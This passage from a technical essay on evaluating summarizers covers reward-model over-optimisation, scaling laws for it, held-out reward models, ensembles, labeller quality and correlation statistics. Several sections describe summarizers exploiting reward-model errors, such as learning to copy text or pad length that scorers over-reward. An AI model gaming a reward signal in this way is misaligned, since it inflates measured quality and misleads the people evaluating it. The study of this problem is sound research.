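Two other results from the study favour the first possibility. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two varied summaries from one summarizer trained by reinforcement learning, but 73% of the time on pairs from the smaller supervised summarizer. The smaller reward model, which wasn't used to train the larger summarizer, declined more than the larger one, from 67.5% to 57.4%. If the summarizer had mainly exploited errors peculiar to the larger reward model, the smaller one should have declined less.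 This evidence isn't decisive, because the two reward models learned from the same comparisons and probably share many errors.

Selection alone can also lower agreement. In the example above, the score correctly ranks two random drafts by quality 75% of the time, but only about 63% of the time for two summaries that each won a separate best-of-64 draw. The rate drops because the winners all have similar, high scores but still vary a good deal in quality.

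A more basic limitation is that both summaries in every pair came from the same summarizer. Suppose training had taught it a trick that earns every summary 2 undeserved points. The 2 points would cancel within each pair and leave the agreement rate unchanged, but any comparison with another summarizer would be wrong by 2 points. The 62.3% agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how inflated the average score is. Measuring that requires human comparisons between the optimised summaries and others, such as the comparisons with the references.

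### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Human labels are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. With these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

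- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast over-optimisation erodes the gain. Both can depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N would reach a peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts. The gain would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion drafts, so best-of-N could go past its peak but would never in practice lose its whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

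Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher peaks. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but an evaluator still can't assume a score is sound just because the training included a penalty.

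They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Selecting for random error, as in the best-of-64 example, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't by itself make the gold score fall. They think the fall comes mostly from texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

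The study's main weakness is that its gold judge was a model. Like the proxies, it used the GPT-3 architecture, so it probably shared some of their errors. A summarizer that exploited a shared error would have raised both scores. With human judges, quality might peak earlier. The setup also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Still, Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons show the same rise and fall.

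Later studies extend the pattern but still rely on models as judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Adding a length correction to training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the number of training comparisons limits the gain. They prove that, if the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

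gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. At best, one can find the highest-quality response among the relevant ones, and the maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model adds risk without raising the limit.

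To test this, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model and recorded the best gold score each proxy reached with best-of-N. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Returns clearly diminish fast, since using 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Summarizer developers can't use the formula to find a stopping point in nats, because hardly any summary fits two documents, and p, taken literally, would be close to zero. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

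### A reference-free metric is also a summarizer

A reward model sees the document and the summary, which is also all that a summarizer has to work with. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, build a general objection on this. If a metric assigns a score M(x, y) to a summary y of a document x, then for every document there is a summary with the highest possible score:

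g(x) = the summary y that maximises M(x, y)

The function g is itself a summarizer, and by definition no other summarizer can beat it on that metric. The top-scoring system is therefore known in advance, and anyone who wants a higher score only has to search for g(x) more efficiently. If g produces poor summaries, a summarizer that produces better ones will still score lower.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on QuestEval, a reference-free metric for summaries. QuestEval generates questions from both the document and the summary, and checks how many it can answer correctly from the other text. They built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the QuestEval score most. On two sets of CNN/DM summaries, with 16 and 25 summarizers, these summaries got the highest QuestEval score. On the larger set, their ROUGE-2 score was among the lowest. Deutsch and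 colleagues found similar results for translation. One metric gave a better score to a translation of a German sentence about a man with a hangover when it said he had "only one powerful cat", because the German word for hangover can also mean cat.

They then used the summaries that QuestEval scored highest as references. The summarizers' similarity to these references correlated with their QuestEval scores at 0.86 and 0.89 on the two datasets. Scoring a summarizer with QuestEval is thus roughly like measuring how closely its summaries resemble the ones QuestEval scores highest.

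Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Nearly every summarizer scored higher on QuestEval than the human-written references, which Deutsch and colleagues take as a sign of bias against human text. But Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also rated some machine-written news summaries above those references. Deutsch and colleagues judged quality with metrics such as ROUGE instead of asking people, a limitation they acknowledge. The high correlations could also arise partly because both measures track quality. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found no sign that one of the translation metrics ranked systems too highly because their output resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias can exist even if it didn't distort those rankings.

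The argument is also weaker than it seems, because having a favourite summary doesn't by itself make a judge unreliable. A human reader who judges a summary from the document alone has one too. A favourite becomes a problem when the metric makes mistakes and can practically be queried millions of times. Reward models may be less biased than QuestEval on ordinary summaries, since they learn from human choices. COMET-QE, the translation metric trained on human ratings, was less biased against human text than the others. But training a summarizer on a reward model moves its output towards that model's g(x), and the results may resemble the fridge summary.

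Deutsch and colleagues still recommend these metrics for diagnosis, such as flagging translations that may contain serious errors, or checking fluency and faithfulness to the document, where a reference adds little. A reward model could likewise pick out the 50 lowest-scoring summaries for someone to read. An error there would waste a few minutes of the reader's time but wouldn't change which summarizer is judged better.

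### Held-out reward models

The most common remedy is to train the summarizer on one reward model and score it with another. How well this works depends on what the two models have in common. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the TL;DR comparisons, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

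The reward models differed much more on optimised summaries. When one reward model picked the best of up to 64 summaries, it gave its picks the highest scores. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored those picks lower, and those fine-tuned from other pretrained models scored them lower still. This gap persisted in larger models. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. The reward models' rankings also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

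A held-out reward model built on the same pretrained model as the training reward model will overstate the gain, even if it has never seen the summarizer's output. Eisenstein and colleagues make this criticism of a 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one for training and the other for measurement. Different pretraining helps, but the scores from differently pretrained models in the T5 experiment could still be too high because all 25 models used the same architecture and human labels.

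Training the evaluator on different data removes errors specific to the original labels, but it may also change what the score measures. If another company's labellers preferred shorter summaries, a reward model trained on their choices would give long summaries lower scores, even if the summarizer had not exploited its reward. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with both a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on any of the reward data.

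A held-out scorer also becomes less independent as it is used to select models. A team that saves 20 versions of a summarizer during training and releases the one with the highest held-out score has done best-of-20 selection on that scorer. The team would then need another scorer or human judgements to report a fair figure.

### Ensembles

A team can combine several reward models during training, instead of keeping the second one for evaluation, in the hope that their errors cancel. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed cautious ways to combine them, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree.

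If each reward model adds its own unknown constant to every score for a document, the model with the lowest score may simply be the one with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero. Ensembles of five worked better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained differently worked best, but none eliminated over-optimisation. Summaries became too long when the team optimised for general quality and too short when it optimised for factual consistency, because all the members of an ensemble made similar errors.

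Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J scorers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, but no number of scorers can reduce it below 0.5. In the best-of-64 example, selecting by the average of five such scorers would raise quality by 1.85 points instead of 1.65, and the measured gain would include another 1.1 points of error. An unlimited number would raise quality by 1.9 points, and a third of the measured gain would still be error. Averaging helps even less when the ensemble serves only as a held-out judge. If each member's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the scorer that made the selection, the average gain is 2.5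 points by each member's scores and also by the ensemble's.

Agreement among the scorers doesn't show that they are right either. If every scorer overrates a certain kind of summary by 1 point, the scores are the same as if those summaries really were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that one can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so one needs an outside measure of quality. That measure will be noisy, and its noise looks just like an error shared by all the scorers. With two outside measures whose errors are independent, one can separate the noise from the shared error.

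*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that ensembles reduce over-optimization but can't eliminate it without more information about unfamiliar responses. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews attempts to strengthen individual reward models and notes that the strengthened models can still inherit systematic biases.

### Fresh labels on the new summaries

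Labellers can supply that missing information by judging the optimised summaries. Stiennon and colleagues did this between versions of their reward model. About 15,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final version included at least one summary optimised against the previous version. More than half of these were between two summaries from the same heavily optimised summarizer. Such pairs at least give the new reward model examples of the odd phrasing that the previous one scored too highly. The study doesn't isolate how much this helped, because the final version was also trained on more data overall.

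Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score rises by β d log k if a team splits its reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining corrects errors on unfamiliar texts, but it doesn't remove the loss from selecting for random error.

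New labels also become outdated once the team trains on them, because the next summarizer will exploit whatever errors the new reward model still has. For evaluation, it is therefore better to label the final summarizer's output and keep those labels out of its training. The team can use them to check the reward score or to train a separate scorer for later comparisons. If the same labellers supplied the training data, their tastes will still favour the new summarizer.

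### Should training and evaluation share a model?

Gehrmann wants reward models and metrics to share methods without replacing each other, mainly because of Goodhart's law. A model may represent human preferences well on common inputs but diverge from them on rare ones, which optimisation tends to produce. Gehrmann also worries about a monoculture, in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimises. Developers would then fit their systems to the quirks of those benchmarks, with few independent measures left to reveal it.

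The experiments support a narrower rule than Gehrmann's. A reward model can be a useful metric for summarizers that were developed without it or closely related reward models. Development includes reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and choosing which version to release. Readers can't tell from a score which reward models were used in development, so a team that reports one should list them all, with each model's pretrained base and the source of its labels.

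## Collecting human judgements that can test a metric

A reward model is trained on human choices, so collecting more choices from the same people is a weak test of it. If those people preferred summaries for the wrong reasons, their new labels will repeat the mistake and agree with the model's scores. A team therefore has to choose its questions carefully and find judges whose habits the model has not already learned.

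### Comparisons, ratings and counted facts

Comparisons between summaries test a reward score most directly, because the score is meant to predict such choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four summaries at a time, which spreads the time spent reading the document over more summaries. But a choice doesn't show whether the winner is good or why it won. If one summary leaves out the main point and the other gets a name wrong, labellers can reasonably disagree about which fault is worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a summary's problems or correct them instead. People who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each problem is real.

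Ratings on separate qualities help identify what is wrong with a summary. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7, with written rules for the scores. A summary that adds even a small detail not in the post can get at most 5 for accuracy. Ratings also show how good summaries are in absolute terms, which pairwise choices cannot. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the larger summarizer trained on human feedback and to 23% of the reference summaries.

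It is hard to keep the meaning of a rating scale fixed. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 early on and found that two good labellers often used the scale differently. When most scores were 7 or 8, careless labellers could use simple strategies to escape detection. Labellers also adjusted their standards as the texts changed during training.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, replaced the overall judgement with many small ones. For their benchmark, RoSE, they split each reference summary into atomic content units (ACUs), which are short statements of a single fact. "The council rejected the plan to close the library", for instance, might become "The council rejected a plan" and "The plan was to close the library". Crowdworkers then marked which of these facts each machine-written summary contained, and the share of facts present is the summary's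 score. A longer summary has room for more facts, so a second version of the score multiplies this share by

exp( min(0, (1 − summary length / reference length) / α) )

where α controls the penalty for length. With α = 2, a summary 50% longer than the reference keeps 78% of its score. On CNN/DM, the adjustment cut one summarizer's lead over another from 8.1 points out of 100 to 0.8, because its summaries were about 40% longer.

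Workers agreed well on these small questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Alpha was only 0.22 when workers from the same pool rated how well a summary covered its article. But counting reference facts can't reveal invented details, and it treats the reference's choice of content as correct.

### How the question changes the ranking

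Liu and colleagues also had workers rate summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5 on three other criteria: how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, how well it covered the article's important information, and how closely its content matched the reference. The table gives the averages for four summarizers and the references, with the share of reference facts (before the length adjustment) in the last column.

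| Summarizer | Liking, article hidden | Coverage of article | Match to reference | Share of reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3, used without fine-tuning, ranked first when workers judged summaries without a reference and last when they judged them against one. A reward model that ranked GPT-3 first would therefore look excellent on the first set of judgements and poor on the second. Because a reward model is not given the reference, judgements based on the document are the fairer main test.

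Liu and colleagues suspect that workers' general taste in summaries influenced their ratings of how well each summary covered the article. Across 12 fine-tuned summarizers, average coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.926 with how much workers liked the summaries without seeing the article, and 0.875 with summary length. Longer, better-written summaries may simply have covered more, but a small check on four workers, with about 20 examples each, supports the first explanation. A worker's coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.404 with that worker's own ratings without the article, but only 0.188 with other workers' coverage ratings.

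A team can check whether the reward score depends on the source document by asking a few judges to rate the summaries with the document hidden. If the score predicts those ratings as well as it predicts judgements made with the document, it may mostly reflect general taste. A list of facts from the document would also help check content, although someone would have to decide which facts matter, and people disagree about that.

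### When labellers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers based on GPT-2 with 60,000 human judgements bought from the labelling company Scale AI. The labellers preferred the new summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and 84% of news articles (CNN/DM). But the summarizers had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DM. Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later wrote that the labellers had rated these summaries as good, while the researchers had considered them fairly poor.

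The labellers' preference for copied summaries was partly reasonable. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised summarizer that paraphrased more.

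Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied text to human-written references so strongly. The researchers also suggest that copying is very easy to check, so labellers who mainly looked for it could work quickly. The team didn't notice this in time, partly because they were retraining the reward model on new labels as they arrived, which made quality control harder.

Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. Three labellers voted on each summary in the final comparisons, but a majority vote only cancels errors that labellers make independently, and these labellers may have relied on the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it.

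Researchers agreed with each other more often than with labellers. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

Vasilyev and Bohannon (2020), in *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?*, question more broadly whether annotators judge summaries as ordinary readers would. A reader uses a summary to learn what a text contains, while an annotator has to produce a score and may favour whatever makes scoring quick. They tested this indirectly with BLANC, a metric that measures how much a summary helps a language model guess hidden words in the document. BLANC agreed better with expert ratings of coherence, consistency and fluency when they calculated it only on the document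 sentences that the summary helped with most. This would be expected if the experts had read only the passages that seemed relevant, but it doesn't prove that they did. The result does show that a change to a metric can raise its agreement with people without making it a better measure of the whole summary.

### Training and monitoring labellers

Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure to avoid repeating the copying problem. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they were shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

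Labellers read the summaries before the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. People who have already read the post can fill in a missing detail without noticing, so this order exposes ambiguities they would otherwise miss. The labellers then compared the summaries against the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that summary B was better.

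Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool. The team used these shared comparisons to measure agreement and to show labellers where they differed from others. Researchers also labelled some comparisons, answered questions in a chat room and discussed difficult cases on video calls. The team dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

Most batches included new comparisons between the supervised summarizer and the references to detect drift in labellers' standards. If those standards had changed, each side's share of wins would probably have changed too, but it stayed roughly constant. However, labellers could have come to prefer a feature found only in the newer, optimised summaries without affecting this result.

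On pairs from the smaller supervised summarizer, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. A trained labeller could replace a researcher about as well as another researcher could. When researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed on about 95% of them, which suggests that discussion can settle most disagreements, although some of that agreement may come from one person deferring to another.

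In the training data, a single label matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels did so 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs, to label as many pairs as possible. Removing low-confidence labels or the less reliable workers generally didn't improve the reward model.

Extra votes are worth more in a test set, because random errors in the labels make every metric look less accurate. The test set should also keep its difficult pairs. When choosing between reward models, the team used only labels confident enough that they expected 80% of them to match a researcher's choice. Accuracy on such a set would overstate how well a metric does on ordinary pairs.

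### Experts and crowdworkers

Hiring experts is another way to get careful judgements. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of summaries from 16 summarizers for 100 CNN/DM articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

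Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation of almost 0 between the average scores of experts and those of crowdworkers. One summary of a story about a palace guard was accurate but included the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Crowdworkers tended to give similar scores for all four qualities, perhaps because their overall impression influenced each one. A reward model that agreed with the experts could therefore do badly when tested against the crowd ratings.

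Agreement within each group would not have revealed this. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts reached 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. They may have corrected real mistakes, but they may also have moved towards the majority, as Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, so the 0.71 isn't evidence that three new experts working separately would agree that well. The better reason to trust the experts is that their scores make sense when you read the summaries, at least in the examples the paper prints.

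### Independent judges

Stiennon and colleagues' procedure was careful, but their final evaluation seemed to use the same labellers who had supplied the training data. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out in a comment on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a LessWrong post about the study. A summarizer tuned to someone's preferences will naturally please that person more than one that was not. The supervised summarizers and the references were not tuned to the labellers' preferences, so their lower ratings are partly to be expected.

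The researchers' own judgements partly answer this objection. In the comparisons behind the main results, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. Unlike in the copying case, the labellers' tastes were not very different from the researchers'. But the researchers had trained the labellers and kept those who agreed with them, so the two groups were not independent.

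An agreement rate can also hide a one-sided bias. For example, labellers preferred the smaller summarizer trained on human feedback over the references 61% of the time. If the 73% agreement rate holds for those pairs, researchers disagreed with labellers on 27% of them. If every disagreement went the same way, researchers could have preferred the summarizer as little as 34% or as much as 88% of the time. Such extremes are unlikely, but researchers would have to report their own preference rate to rule them out.

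Another OpenAI study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), tested reward models on labellers whose choices they had not learned from. The team divided its labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy on the held-out labellers was within three points of accuracy on the labellers used in training. The two figures were 72.4% and 69.6%, and the appendix appears to assign the higher one to the held-out labellers, which is probably a slip. Reward models can therefore learn more than the quirks of particular people. However, all five groups came from the same pool of labellers, so the test can't detect tastes that the whole pool shared.

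A stricter test would use new judges, recruited separately from the people whose judgements trained the reward model and preferably instructed by someone outside the team that built it. Each judge should see the summaries in a random order, without knowing which system wrote them. Even with the names hidden, experienced labellers might recognise an optimised summarizer by its style.

Neither the reward model nor the summarizers should have seen the documents in training. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their posts for this purpose.

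The summaries should come from the systems the team wants to compare, including any trained on the reward. Older collections are a poor substitute. In Fabbri and colleagues' results, twelve summarizers averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 for factual consistency, while two averaged below 3.5. A metric can do well on those ratings by separating the few bad summarizers from the rest, even if it can't rank two good ones.

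### Errors that people miss

As summaries improve, their remaining errors become harder to notice. On the same forum page, another commenter called OpenAI's book summaries "extremely accurate" but quoted one of *Frankenstein* to show that it still missed the moral. That summary begins with Mary Shelley, the book's author, rescuing a stranger from a sledge, but in the novel an explorer named Walton rescues him.

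*Averaging Bias* (2026) examines a similar problem in the human labels used to test measures of factual accuracy. People may call a whole summary faithful even when one sentence is not, as if they were averaging over the sentences instead of judging by the worst. The study compares these whole-summary labels with sentence-by-sentence checks by people and by five language models.

The models also miss errors. In a set of CNN/DM summaries, people found both faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28%, compared with an average of 14% for the models. The human figure comes from at most 25 summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, if accuracy matters, it is safer to ask judges about each sentence, then choose and state a method for combining their answers.

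Long documents make careless reading more likely. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowdworkers, after screening them, running several pilots and offering a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% passed, even though the researchers had designed the check to be simple and visible. They conclude that crowdworkers are unsuitable for subjective judgements of longer texts. This is only one study, and trained labellers paid by the hour might do much better, though they would be expensive.

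### Labellers who use language models

A labeller who finds the reading tedious can also ask a language model for the answer. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that about a third of 168 workers used one when asked to summarize scientific abstracts. The researchers based this estimate on the text workers wrote, which isn't available when labellers only choose between two summaries. Copied answers would be especially harmful if the language model tends to choose the summaries that the reward model scores highly, because the reward model would then seem to agree with people more than it does.

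*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect such copying from the choices alone. The team running the test gets a language model's answers to the same questions, then picks two questions to which the model gave the same answer. A worker gains a point if their answer to the first question matches another worker's answer to it, and loses a point if it matches that other worker's answer to the second. Averaged over many questions, the score measures agreement between workers that isn't due to the model's answers.

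For example, suppose a model picks A for all 100 pairs of summaries, but most people prefer A in 50 pairs and B in the other 50. If honest workers make the popular choice 90% of the time, two of them will give the same answer on a pair 82% of the time. Their answers on different pairs will match 50% of the time, so an honest worker's average score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Someone who copies the model always answers A, which matches an honest worker's answer 50% of the time in both cases, so their average score is 0.

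The method worked well in Zhang and colleagues' simulations of workers who copied a model or guessed on some questions. It is less reliable against someone who forms an opinion and then combines it with the model's answer. It also requires several people to answer the same questions, which is another reason to have a shared pool.

Some teams give judges a model's answer and ask them to review it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators who labelled themes in quotes from community conversations. When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, about 40% of those labels had majority support. When they saw the suggestions first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. With the suggestions, annotators felt more confident but did not work faster.

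The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones, was 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. An evaluation of a reward model would have the same problem if judges saw its scores, or another model's verdict, before choosing. Labelling themes is different from judging summaries, though, and better models might make better suggestions. A team that wants a model to point out possible errors can record each judge's unaided choice first and keep any revised choice separate.

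## Measuring agreement with humans and correcting the scores

Once a team has human judgements it trusts, it can compare them with the metric's scores. The result is usually a single number, such as a correlation of 0.5 or an agreement rate of 65%, which can look respectable even when the metric ranks two summarizers in the wrong order. The team can also use the judgements to measure the metric's error for a particular summarizer, then subtract that error from the summarizer's score.

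### Agreement on summaries and on summarizers

Suppose N summarizers each summarize the same M documents. Let x_ij be the metric's score for summarizer i on document j, and z_ij the human score for the same summary. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define agreement at two levels:

- summary-level agreement = the average, over documents j, of Corr( x_1j … x_Nj ; z_1j … z_Nj );
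- system-level agreement = Corr( x̄_1 … x̄_N ; z̄_1 … z̄_N ).

Corr is any correlation coefficient, and x̄_i and z̄_i are summarizer i's averages over all the documents. Picking the best of several drafts requires summary-level agreement, while deciding which summarizer to release requires system-level agreement.

Both definitions suit reward scores, because the unknown constant a reward model can add to each document's scores cancels in both. It doesn't cancel if one pools all N × M summaries into a single correlation, so a reward model could rank every document's summaries perfectly and still get a mediocre result.

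Pearson's r, the most familiar correlation coefficient, measures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. A single extreme point can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which one distant point raises r to 0.99, while a coefficient that uses only the order of the scores is 0.82.

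That coefficient is Kendall's τ. To calculate it, take every possible pair of items and count the pairs that the metric and people rank the same way (C) and the pairs they rank in opposite ways (D). If there are no ties,

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

τ = (C − D) / (C + D) = 2 × accuracy − 1

A τ of 0.4 therefore means that the metric orders 70% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0 means 50%, which is guessing.

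### Ties

People often rate two good summaries the same, but a reward model almost never gives two different texts the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch et al.) used translation data in which expert scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Two trained metrics each gave tied scores on no more than 1.3% of pairs.

The usual version of Kendall's coefficient for data with ties is

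τ_b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m) )

where T_h counts the pairs that tie only in the human scores and T_m those that tie only in the metric's. It gives no credit for predicting a tie correctly. Suppose people score six summaries 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it invents an order for six pairs that people thought equal. Their τ_b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77. The paper proposes counting a tie as correct when people and the metric both have one:

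accuracy with ties = (C + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

On this measure the two metrics get 93% and 60%.

τ_b also has a loophole. If a metric gives every summary of a document the same score, the formula divides by zero, and researchers normally leave that document out of the average. When the team rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, its average correlation rose by a wide margin, because many of the hard cases had dropped out.

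Accuracy with ties closes the loophole but puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage. The paper corrects this with tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than some threshold and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the threshold is easy to interpret. A gap of 0.2 nats, for example, predicts a 55% preference, which is close to a tie. It is safer to choose the threshold on one part of the labels and measure accuracy on the rest.

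If labellers must pick a winner every time, the data has no ties, but some pairs of summaries are still equally good. Labellers' choices on those pairs are close to random, so no metric can predict them.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Correlations have a ceiling for the same reason that agreement rates do. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, split the variance of human ratings into two parts. One part, σ_f², comes from real differences between summaries, measured by the average opinion of unlimited readers. The other, σ_a², comes from readers who disagree about the same summary. Let γ be σ_a²/σ_f². Even a metric that always matched the average opinion would have a correlation of only

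1 / √(1 + γ)

with one reader's ratings. For the overall quality of CNN/DM summaries, rated from 1 to 3, γ was 1.00, so the ceiling is 0.71. Averaging three ratings per summary divides γ by three and raises the ceiling to 0.87. The expected correlation between two single readers is lower than either figure, at 1/(1 + γ) = 0.50.

This noise affects system-level comparisons less, because each summarizer's score is an average over many documents. Kryściński and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues in which inconsistent annotators hardly affected the ranking of summarizers, but the ranking of individual summaries improved when annotators were more consistent.

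### Random error and error linked to a summarizer

A metric's own errors can average out too. Chaganty and colleagues also studied systems that answer questions in free text. For one of them, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgements of single answers was only 0.31, yet average ROUGE-L scores ranked the systems well. But errors cancel only if they don't depend on which system wrote the text.

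Suppose people prefer summarizer A to summarizer B on 45% of documents, so B is better. Two metrics choose between the same summaries:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate where people prefer A | 35% | 25% |
| Error rate where people prefer B | 35% | 45% |
| Agreement with people | 65% | 64% |
| Share of documents on which the metric prefers A | 48.5% | 58.5% |

If people prefer A on a share p of documents, and the metric is wrong on a share a of A's wins and a share b of B's wins, then the metric prefers A on

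p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

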